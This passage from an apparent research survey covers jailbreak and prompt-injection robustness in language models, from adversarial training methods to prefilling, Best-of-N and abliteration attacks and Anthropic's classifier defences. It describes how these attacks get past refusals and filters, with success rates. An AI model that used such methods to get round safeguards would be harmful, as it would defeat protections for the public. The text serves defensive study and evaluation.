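The results for the 12 defences also don't show whether searching for attacks during training would have helped. StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers were all trained without such a search, and the study included no matched models trained with one. The closest case is Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained with a worst-case objective, which the trained attacker got past in every case.

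### Searching over text during training

R2D2, which the creators of the HarmBench benchmark introduced in 2024, is the most direct translation of Mądry's method. It runs GCG during fine-tuning and teaches the model to refuse the results. Zou and colleagues tested it against several attacks, alongside an ordinary model of the same size and family:

| Attack | Mistral 7B Instruct | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
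| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |

The two models also differ in the rest of their fine-tuning, so not every difference comes from the search. R2D2 resisted the attack it had trained against but did little better than the ordinary model when another language model reworded the requests. Rephrasing requests as past-tense questions later defeated it on 98% of them. R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary model.

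GCG takes a lot of compute, which is a particular problem for adversarial training because it needs fresh attacks throughout, as Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. Training on the attacks GCG finds may still protect against some attacks it was not trained on. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues in which training against added text of one length also protected against much longer additions. But the longer additions were strings of the same kind, so this result does not show protection against rewordings.

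One alternative is to train the attacker alongside the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to play both roles, rewriting harmful requests and then responding to them, while a reward model scores the outcome. If the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender is provably safe, as judged by the reward model, against every input the attacker could produce. But training may stop well short of an equilibrium, and the reward model can be wrong. The attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

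### Searching inside the model

A model's internal states are lists of continuous numbers, so a program can follow gradients through them as it does through pixels. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses Mądry's search to find a change to those states, within a fixed ℓ2 limit, that pushes the model towards a harmful completion. It then trains the model to behave well despite the change.

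Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches over the vectors that represent the tokens of the request. For a request with vectors $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, one version solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta}\;\Big[\log \pi_\theta(h \mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner search makes the harmful answer more probable relative to the refusal, and the weight update then makes it less probable. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this search takes orders of magnitude less compute than searching over text.

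Users can't type most of the vectors this search visits, so it isn't obvious why the search should help against typed attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It proves an upper limit on the error that added adversarial examples can cause in a simplified transformer that learns linear regression, and this limit falls as the search radius used in training grows. A linear regression model has no refusals, so the proof makes the effect plausible for language models but doesn't establish its size. MixAT (Dékány et al., 2025) adds some text attacks to the continuous search and has a similar running time.

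### Removing the refusal signal instead of searching

Yu and colleagues try to avoid the search. They take the average internal state of a model at the end of harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and call the resulting direction the refusal feature. When GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN or a hand-written jailbreak succeeds, the attacked request tends to look more like a harmless one along this direction. Resetting the feature to its usual value for harmful requests made all four attacks largely ineffective, which suggests that the shift causes the attacks to succeed.

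Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests while holding the refusal feature, a direction in the model's activations, at its average value for harmless requests. This simulates what an attack does inside the model. ReFAT is more than plain augmentation because it recalculates the direction for each batch, so the simulated attack changes with the model. It still assumes that attacks will keep working through this feature. Yu and colleagues showed that attacks do so in models with ordinary refusal training, but a model that has learned to refuse without the feature may have other weak points. The researchers report consistent drops in attack success on three models, with much less computation than earlier adversarial training.

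DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), finds the refusal direction once, before fine-tuning, and then removes it at random during training. It also adds recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. Because the direction is fixed and training involves no search, this is augmentation applied to internal states. In one set of results after training, prefilling, the attack most like the training data, succeeded 0.2% of the time, and GCG succeeded 8.0% of the time. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, a disguise that neither part of the training covered, succeeded 73.5% of the time.

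### Several defences under the same attacks

Hu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama 3 8B, using 100 harmful requests. Their attacks included GCG, Best-of-N and Inpainting. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a request. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write requests that could naturally have led to a given opening of a harmful answer.

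The paper's own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses training data from the same generator. For each harmful answer, DAT generates 1,000 requests, keeps the 16 that worked best on the original model, and runs continuous adversarial training on those. The paper also includes a model trained on the generated requests with no search. The last column gives compliance on XSTest, where a lower figure suggests more over-refusal.

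| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| Latent adversarial | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Continuous adversarial | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated requests, no search | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
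| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The models in the bottom two rows both trained on the generated requests, but only DAT also searched around each request for the worst change. This is the comparison needed to follow up the image experiments. Adding the search cut Best-of-N's success rate from 88% to 0% and GCG's from 20% to 8%. Best-of-N samples its changes at random, so an attacker could beat the model trained without the search on most requests just by trying repeatedly.

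Search alone had the opposite weakness. Continuous adversarial training stopped Best-of-N completely, but Inpainting still succeeded 88% of the time. Hu and colleagues explain this by separating two sources of error: failing to find the worst change near a training example, and training on too few kinds of example. A better search fixes only the first. When they increased the number of generated requests per harmful answer from one to 16, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. Rebuffi's image classifiers combined generated pictures with a search for much the same reason.

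The last row favours DAT, however, because Inpainting uses the generator that produced DAT's training data, and all of DAT's advantage comes from that attack. Hu and colleagues ran four other attacks, including PAIR and repeated sampling of the plain request. The individual rates imply that at least one of those four succeeded on between 4% and 10% of requests for MixAT, 13% and 17% for continuous adversarial training, and 8% and 18% for DAT. MixAT may well be the most robust of the three if the attacker doesn't have the generator. Real attackers can download it, though, so the weakness that Inpainting exposed in the other models is real. It is still unknown how DAT would perform against natural requests from a different source.

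Circuit Breakers had no drop in XSTest compliance, but its developers had trained it on XSTest. The searching methods all lost about 20 points.

### A search that worked against prompt injection

The strongest results are on prompt injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic recipe of Meta SecAlign and adds a search over text to the training loop. For each training example, in each of 30 rounds, a commercial language model proposes eight planted instructions, the current version of the defended model responds to them, and another model scores the results. The defended model then trains on the best of the 240 instructions. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

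They also changed the training loss. DPO holds a model close to its original version, and on text with a planted instruction the original version tends to obey it. The new loss compares the model with how the original behaves on the clean text:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x')-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the clean text, $x'$ is the same text with a planted instruction, $a$ is the response to the user's task, $b$ is the response to the planted instruction, and $\pi_0$ is the original model. This requires the clean text, which has no equivalent in refusal training.

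The larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, had no search of its own. It trained on the instructions that the search had already found against Llama. The table gives success rates for three attacks that the training didn't use:

| Model and attack | Simple injections, DPO | Searched injections, DPO | Searched injections, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evolutionary search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
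| Llama, trained attacker | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, evolutionary search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, trained attacker | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

For Llama, the search alone cut the evolutionary attack's success rate by two thirds, without any change to the loss. On AgentDojo, the attack used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 78.8% of the time against a Qwen model with Meta SecAlign's training and 8.8% of the time against one with the new training. The model with the new training still completed slightly more of the benchmark's ordinary tasks than the undefended Qwen.

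Stored attacks can evidently protect a new model against adaptive attackers if a strong enough search produced them. Qwen's training was a form of augmentation, since its attacks came from a closed collection built against another model. Chen and colleagues also tested the stored instructions in a different training method, SecOPD. When they replaced its usual simple instructions with the stored ones and changed nothing else, the evolutionary attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. With DPO, Qwen remained much more vulnerable than Llama to two of the three attacks, as one would expect if some weaknesses are particular to each model. That gap almost disappeared with the new loss.

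The 8.8% warrants caution. StruQ reported a similar figure, 9%, for TAP, but a different attacker later succeeded every time. Two of the three attacks in the table also resemble the search used in training, since they too use a language model to propose and refine text. The seven AgentDojo attacks that still worked on Qwen tended to present the planted action as a necessary step in the user's task, and Chen and colleagues expect attackers to do this more.

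### Has search helped as much as it did for images?

Searching during training has clearly made language models harder to attack. In the two best-controlled comparisons, adding a search to the same generated requests stopped Best-of-N attacks, and adding one to the same preference training cut the success rate of adaptive injections on Llama by 62% to 75%. Sampling from simple, fixed distributions gave no comparable protection against these attacks.

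Adversarial training helps language models less dependably than image models, mainly because it searches for attacks around a limited set of examples. Mądry's network faced test attacks from the same set it had trained on. R2D2 and continuous adversarial training also did well near the examples they had searched around, but real attackers try other prompts, and natural rewordings got through most of the time. Progress since then has come as much from widening the range of starting examples as from searching harder, so augmentation matters more for language models than its results when used alone would suggest.

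For jailbreaks, the lowest any-attack success rate on Llama 3 8B is still 36%, measured with a fixed set of automated attacks that nobody had adapted to DAT. The automated attackers of 2026 are stronger than GCG, but neither DAT nor SecPO was tested against the skilled human attackers who beat every defence in the 2025 competition.

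## Surveys of released models: one strategy, the best strategy and any strategy

Most of the experiments so far compared models with and without a particular kind of training, but researchers have also surveyed models that developers have already released. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published the largest survey of prefilling, covering 50 model configurations from six providers. On six recent large models, a generic agreeable opening drew harmful answers to 19.6% of requests on average, and the most effective single strategy drew harmful answers to 73.7%. An attacker who could try every strategy succeeded on nearly every request to most of the models.

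### Two ways to count success over 115 attempts

The survey used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, Struppek and colleagues prepared 23 kinds of opening, which they call strategies, in five variants each. They didn't design these openings for any particular model, so the attacks were static.

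Two language models judged each response without seeing the opening. One rated how much the response would help someone cause harm, from 0 to 5, and the other classified it as harmful or not. A response counted as a success only if the first judge rated it at least 4 and the second classified it as harmful.

Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, the two measures are

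$$\text{best strategy:}\;\; \max_{a}\;\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} S(r,a) \qquad\qquad \text{any strategy:}\;\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\;\max_{a}\,S(r,a)$$

They differ only in where the maximum is taken. For the first, the attacker must choose one strategy for all requests, while for the second, the attacker can choose a different one for each request, as in the worst-case objective, but only from these 23.

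More attempts produce more successes even without prefilling, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each plain request 115 times. They divided the answers into 23 groups of five and scored the groups as if they were strategies. The table gives results for the six large models:

| Model | Plain request, best group of 5 | Plain request, all 115 tries | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
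| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

The best-strategy column uses the strategy that worked best on each model, and its mean is 78.6%. The 73.7% in the opening paragraph is the mean for the single strategy that did best across all six models, and it matches GLM-4.7's score by coincidence. The mean for any strategy is 94.7%.

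The generic agreeable opening averaged 19.6%, barely above the 16.3% for the best group of five plain requests, so a tester who had tried only that opening would have found little wrong. Openings that agreed and also named the topic reached 47.1%.

The table also shows that sending GLM-4.7 a plain request 115 times instead of five hardly raised the success rate, so nearly all of its failures were on the same few requests. With prefilling, counting a success by any strategy rather than only the best one added 22 points for GLM-4.7 and 43 for Qwen3-Next Thinking, because different openings worked on different requests. An average over openings would not have shown this.

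### Larger models were no safer

Model size made little difference to how often prefilling attacks succeeded. The any-strategy success rate was 96.6% on the smallest instruction-tuned Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 97.2% on the largest (405 billion). In one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the rate rose with size, from 69.8% to 84.4%.

Larger Llama 3.1 models did seem to resist plain requests better. Over 115 tries, the success rate was 93.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 81.0% for the 70-billion one and 67.0% for the 405-billion one. Prefilling removed this advantage, raising all three rates to between 97% and 99%.

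### Two models that resisted, and how far

Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted better than the other models in the table. GPT-OSS-120B did better still when the prefill entered its reasoning stage, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Any-strategy success was then only 25.1%. (The table above gives its results for a different entry point.)

The size of both exceptions depends on the scoring rule. These are any-strategy success rates under both judges and under each judge alone:

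| Test | Both judges | Graded judge only | Yes-or-no judge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, prefilled | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefilled in the reasoning stage | 25.1% | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 115 plain requests | 0.6% | 7.8% | 46.9% |

The last row suggests that the yes-or-no judge raises many false alarms on GPT-OSS-120B, since it flagged almost half of the plain requests while the graded judge flagged very few. So it is sensible to require both judges to agree, though this may miss some real successes. GPT-OSS-120B's resistance looks substantial under both the combined rule and the graded judge, but Qwen3-Next Thinking's looks much weaker under the graded judge alone.

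Neither model stayed robust when the attack changed. Struppek and colleagues wrote prefills tailored to each model, without extensive optimisation. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, one tailored prefill succeeded on 54.8% of requests and a modified version on 83.8%, more than all 23 general strategies combined. On GPT-OSS-120B, a tailored prefill succeeded on 92.2%. Using the general prefills at another entry point raised any-strategy success to 100% on GPT-OSS-120B and 99.4% on the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

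The other entry point made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. Almost all of the openings lowered its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 10 to 54 points from 96.2%. The tailored prefill lowered it by only 4.8 points. The larger drops would matter to an attacker who needed careful reasoning, but the survey's requests were mostly for information.

### Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal

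Four of the six models in the first table (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Thinking) received their prefills in the reasoning stage. They typically wrote the harmful material at that stage, then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successful attacks because the reasoning often contained well-organised instructions or working code.

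This is the right decision for a downloaded model, because whoever runs it can read all of its output, including the instructions that come before a refusal. If a service hides the reasoning from users, the same response might do no harm, so the survey's figures would overstate the risk there. The late refusals also show that these models can recover after producing harmful text, which is what recovery training aims for, but they do so too late to protect anyone.

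The near-total success rates don't depend on this decision alone. No reasoning text contributed to the results for Qwen3-Next Instruct or GPT-OSS-120B in the first table, where any-strategy success was 97.2% and 100%. When DeepSeek-R1 answered without a reasoning stage, any-strategy success was still 93.9%, although the best strategy's success rate fell from 96.1% to 66.5%.

### Random augmentation as an attack

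Attackers can use augmentation too. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 altered copies of each. The attack needs only text access. It draws every copy from the same fixed distribution and doesn't adapt to refusals, so it repeats a test of average-case robustness until the model fails.

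The attack eventually succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once, without changes, had worked on 0.6% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues read every answer that their automatic judge had flagged, which makes these figures more reliable than most counts over thousands of attempts. Against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, the attack reached 52%.

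With 500 tries per request, the success rate on three leading models was 3.5 to 22 times as high with random changes as with repeating the plain request. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful copies again at an ordinary randomness setting, the copies worked only about 30% of the time. The attack seems to succeed by adding variety to the input, and Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished the successful changes from the others.

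### The curve of success against attempts

For most models, the success rate after $N$ attempts closely followed

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. The left side falls towards zero as success approaches 100%. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, it forms a straight line with slope $-b$.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. A curve through those two points has $b \approx 0.28$ and $a \approx 3.2$, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ by nearly half. On this curve, the success rate is about 63% at 1,000 attempts and reaches 95% at roughly three million. Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points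 across text, images and audio.

Such slow growth is surprising at first, because the chance that every try fails should fall exponentially with the number of independent tries at a request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall for each request. The average follows a power law because requests differ greatly in difficulty. They proved that, under mild conditions, the curve above appears for large $N$ exactly when the density of requests with single-try success rate $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero. Easy requests succeed within a few tries, while a long tail of hard ones keeps the average from reaching 100%. Llama 3 8B had no such tail. Every request succeeded within the allowed attempts, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

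### Later replications and a dispute about the curve

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, repeated the attack on newer models with 1,000 attempts per request. According to one judge, it succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 98% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. According to another, the rates were 89% and 88%. They used a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to model how the chance of success on a single attempt varies across requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The usual shortcut, which assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, was off by 12 points.

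They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. On its first try against GPT-4.1-mini, the random attack did worse than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text. By the fifteenth try it had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 it led 93% to 75%. A survey that allows one attempt per request can therefore rank attacks in the wrong order.

Researchers disagree about what happens after very many attempts. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that the share of requests not yet jailbroken after $k$ tries falls roughly as $k^{-\nu}$ under weak attacks and as $k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$ under strong ones, where $\nu$ and $\mu$ are fitted constants. In their theory, the exponential factor appears when even the safest request has some minimum chance of being jailbroken on each try.

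In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that there is no fixed power law. In tests on Qwen models with 400 requests and up to 10,000 altered copies of each, the exponent kept growing with the number of attempts. Biroli attributes the exponential drop to the limited number of requests, since the average eventually depends on the hardest one. A model of request difficulty fitted to at most 100 copies predicted the unbroken share for much larger numbers of copies to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for Feng's approach. Most of these experiments added noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, which requires access to the weights, but the difficulty model also fitted random changes to characters.

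Biroli's absolute success rates are less trustworthy than the shape of the curve. One judge flagged 4.4% of the answers and another flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The predictions held up under both judges. If the exponent does grow, forecasts based on a fixed power law will underestimate attack success. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

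*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* measures the attacker's computing effort instead of the number of attempts and fits a curve that levels off. It also finds that attacks which reword prompts use that effort more efficiently than optimisation-based attacks.

An attacker can combine random changes with other techniques. When Hughes and colleagues added a long series of invented examples of compliance before each request, the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 74% after 274 attempts, compared with about 6,000 attempts using random changes alone. They suggest collecting successful attacks as training data, which would mean augmenting with the attacker's own distribution. The comparison by Hu and colleagues suggests combining such data with a search during training, since training on generated requests alone did little to stop Best-of-N.

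### Random and guided attacks on closed models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 survey of commercial models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues built attacks from 67 known techniques, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They compared 1,000 random combinations with 500 put together by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

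| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of randomly chosen combinations were universal, compared with 46% of those chosen by experts. The experts didn't tailor their choices to any one model, and they did best mostly in areas where random choice had already worked. Random testing had found the weak areas but greatly understated how easily an informed attacker could exploit them.

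The zeros are good results, but they leave much untested. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal, at 95% confidence, which would be 300,000 in a space of 100 million. Timm and colleagues also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

Such attacks did get through in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). TAP, which searches through rewordings, succeeded in 5.0% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, while one-shot persuasion succeeded in 0.4% and 3.0%. The study attacked the same request several times in different ways, so the share of requests with at least one success could be considerably higher, as any-strategy success was in the prefilling survey.

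### Safeguards built to resist fine-tuning

Some developers of open-weight models try to make refusals survive harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether such safeguards also resist attackers who never change the weights. It covered Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a safeguard meant to ruin the model if someone tampers with it.

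The attackers either combined prefilling with hostile standing instructions or suppressed the model's internal refusal signal while it ran. Both approaches substantially increased harmful responses, and the safeguards designed against fine-tuning remained brittle. Three models, two of them very small, are too few to establish how common the problem is. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using prefilling and abliteration, which removes the refusal signal. It attributes the weakness to the safeguards leaving in place the harmful knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. Its proposed remedy, which includes abliteration in the training objective, reduced the success of both abliteration and fine-tuning attacks.

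Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with abliteration. Abliterated versions of GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen3-Next models gave harmful answers to 78% to 98% of requests over five tries, roughly the same as any-strategy prefilling. A language-model judge preferred the prefilled answers for GPT-OSS-120B and the abliterated model's answers for both Qwen models. Attacks with similar success rates can therefore produce answers that differ in usefulness.

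*TamperBench* (2026) measures the worst case as the greatest damage across many attacks and settings, counting only tampered models that keep most of their ordinary abilities. Without that condition, a model that no longer refuses could appear highly dangerous even if the tampering had left it unable to give much practical help.

### Why surveys cannot identify the cause

None of these surveys can establish whether augmentation made a released model safer. Developers rarely disclose whether their safety data included recovery examples or reworded requests, so researchers can't tell which models had such training. The models also differ in pretraining, preference training and reasoning, and any of these could affect refusals.

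GPT-OSS-120B's resistance in its reasoning stage might come from recovery examples, from training the model to check requests while it reasons, or from something else. Struppek and colleagues suggest that vulnerability to prefilling depends more on training data and alignment than on size. Their explanation fits the similar results across model sizes, but it doesn't identify which part of the training matters. With commercial services, a filter outside the model may have blocked the attack.

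Biroli found that Qwen2.5 7B was far harder to jailbreak after instruction and safety training than before. This narrows the question only a little, because the difference reflects all of that training, and Biroli leaves open how particular methods contribute. A developer could test the effect of augmentation by running the same attacks on two copies of a model whose training differed only in the augmented examples, and could then publish both results.

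## Deployed systems: augmented training data within layered defences

In addition to relying on its model's refusals, a company that runs its own model can check requests and answers with separate filters, suspend suspicious accounts and update its defences after an attack. Augmentation can help train those filters as well as the model. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it does this, so much of the evidence comes from a company testing its own product.

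### Training filters from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that surround Claude. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as Claude writes it. Both are language models fine-tuned to recognise one kind of dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. The training data starts from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's accompanying web page, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

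The researchers build the training set as follows:

1. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and reword these texts, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several such changes.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes further attacks.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless text, which teaches the filters to avoid false alarms.

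This is augmentation, because no step searches for the texts that the current filter handles worst. However, the researchers also revised the filters whenever they noticed a weakness during development, which brings the process closer to adversarial training. They had first tried fine-tuning the model itself on successful attacks, but what it learned didn't carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

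The answer filter has to decide before the answer is complete. Let $t_{1:T}$ be an answer of $T$ tokens, and let $y$ be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T})\;+\;\sum_{T'=1}^{T} L_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps training stable. The second penalises wrong predictions about the whole answer from each of its prefixes. As training proceeds, $p$ shifts from the filter's score at the current token to its highest score so far. This matches how the filter is used, where one score above the threshold stops the answer permanently.

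Recovery training also teaches a model to stop an answer partway through, but this relies on the same model that is writing the harmful text. The filter only judges the text, so it has no tendency to continue writing it. The filter can still act too late. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 already contained harmful information when the filter stopped them.

### Automated tests, paid testers and a public challenge

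Filters cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The test included techniques that the researchers had left out of the augmentation, so the filters had generalised beyond the techniques in their augmented training data. But the attacks were static, and the researchers had set the filters' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible in their own collection.

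The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase, about 19 conversations, was too small to be statistically significant. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the filters required 23.7% more computation.

Anthropic invited people to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying, and none succeeded. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use.

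The testers did find partial jailbreaks. Nine of their 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. The software developer Simon Willison objected to the all-or-nothing goal, arguing that a jailbreak for some of the questions would also reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores implied, because testers had softened the questions or obtained very long answers that happened to mention the right topics.

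In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system whose filters were meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary service it could have updated them.

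The bounty programme had lasted two months without a universal jailbreak, but the public challenge produced one within a week. This shows that a long run of failed attacks guarantees little. The two tests used different questions, so the results don't show that the second system was weaker.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that, in further testing, attacks got past filters that judged requests and answers separately. They replaced the two filters with one that reads each answer together with the request, then looked for ways to run it with less compute.

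The final version begins with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to Claude's internal states. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has already computed those states. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system then combines both scores. The probe and the larger filter were trained on the same kind of synthetic data, but their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate filters. This matters because a second layer adds little protection if it misses the same attacks as the first.

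In the table, a high-risk jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
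| One filter for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few jailbreaks. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate as high as 0.024 per thousand, which is above the 0.019 per thousand measured for the separate filters. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and related attempts by the same person would make the estimate less precise. The guarded model and some of the questions and payments also changed between tests.

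Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older design. But their own version of the older design had a rate of 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that drop.

The zero in the third row covers only the bounty programme. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

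### Turning one observed jailbreak into a thousand examples

None of these results shows how much of the protection came from augmentation, because the filters also benefited from the written rules, the harmless text, the choice of thresholds and the ability of the models they started from. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of augmentation transformations and found that using more generally made the filters more robust at a fixed limit on false alarms. This is evidence that augmentation contributed, but the test used stored attacks, which could not adapt to the filters.

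Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, better isolate the contribution of augmented data. They assume that a provider can't prevent every jailbreak but can recognise some successful ones afterwards, through a review too slow to run on live answers. A language model uses one observed jailbreak to write similar attacks for other harmful requests, about 1,000 for each strategy. The provider then fine-tunes its request filter on these attacks and on harmless requests.

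The researchers tried this with six jailbreak strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. After the filter had trained on material derived from a single example of each strategy, they measured two kinds of attack:

| New attacks | Reduction in success rate |
|---|---|
| Same strategies, different harmful requests | 99.6% |
| Unseen variants of the strategies | 93.6% |

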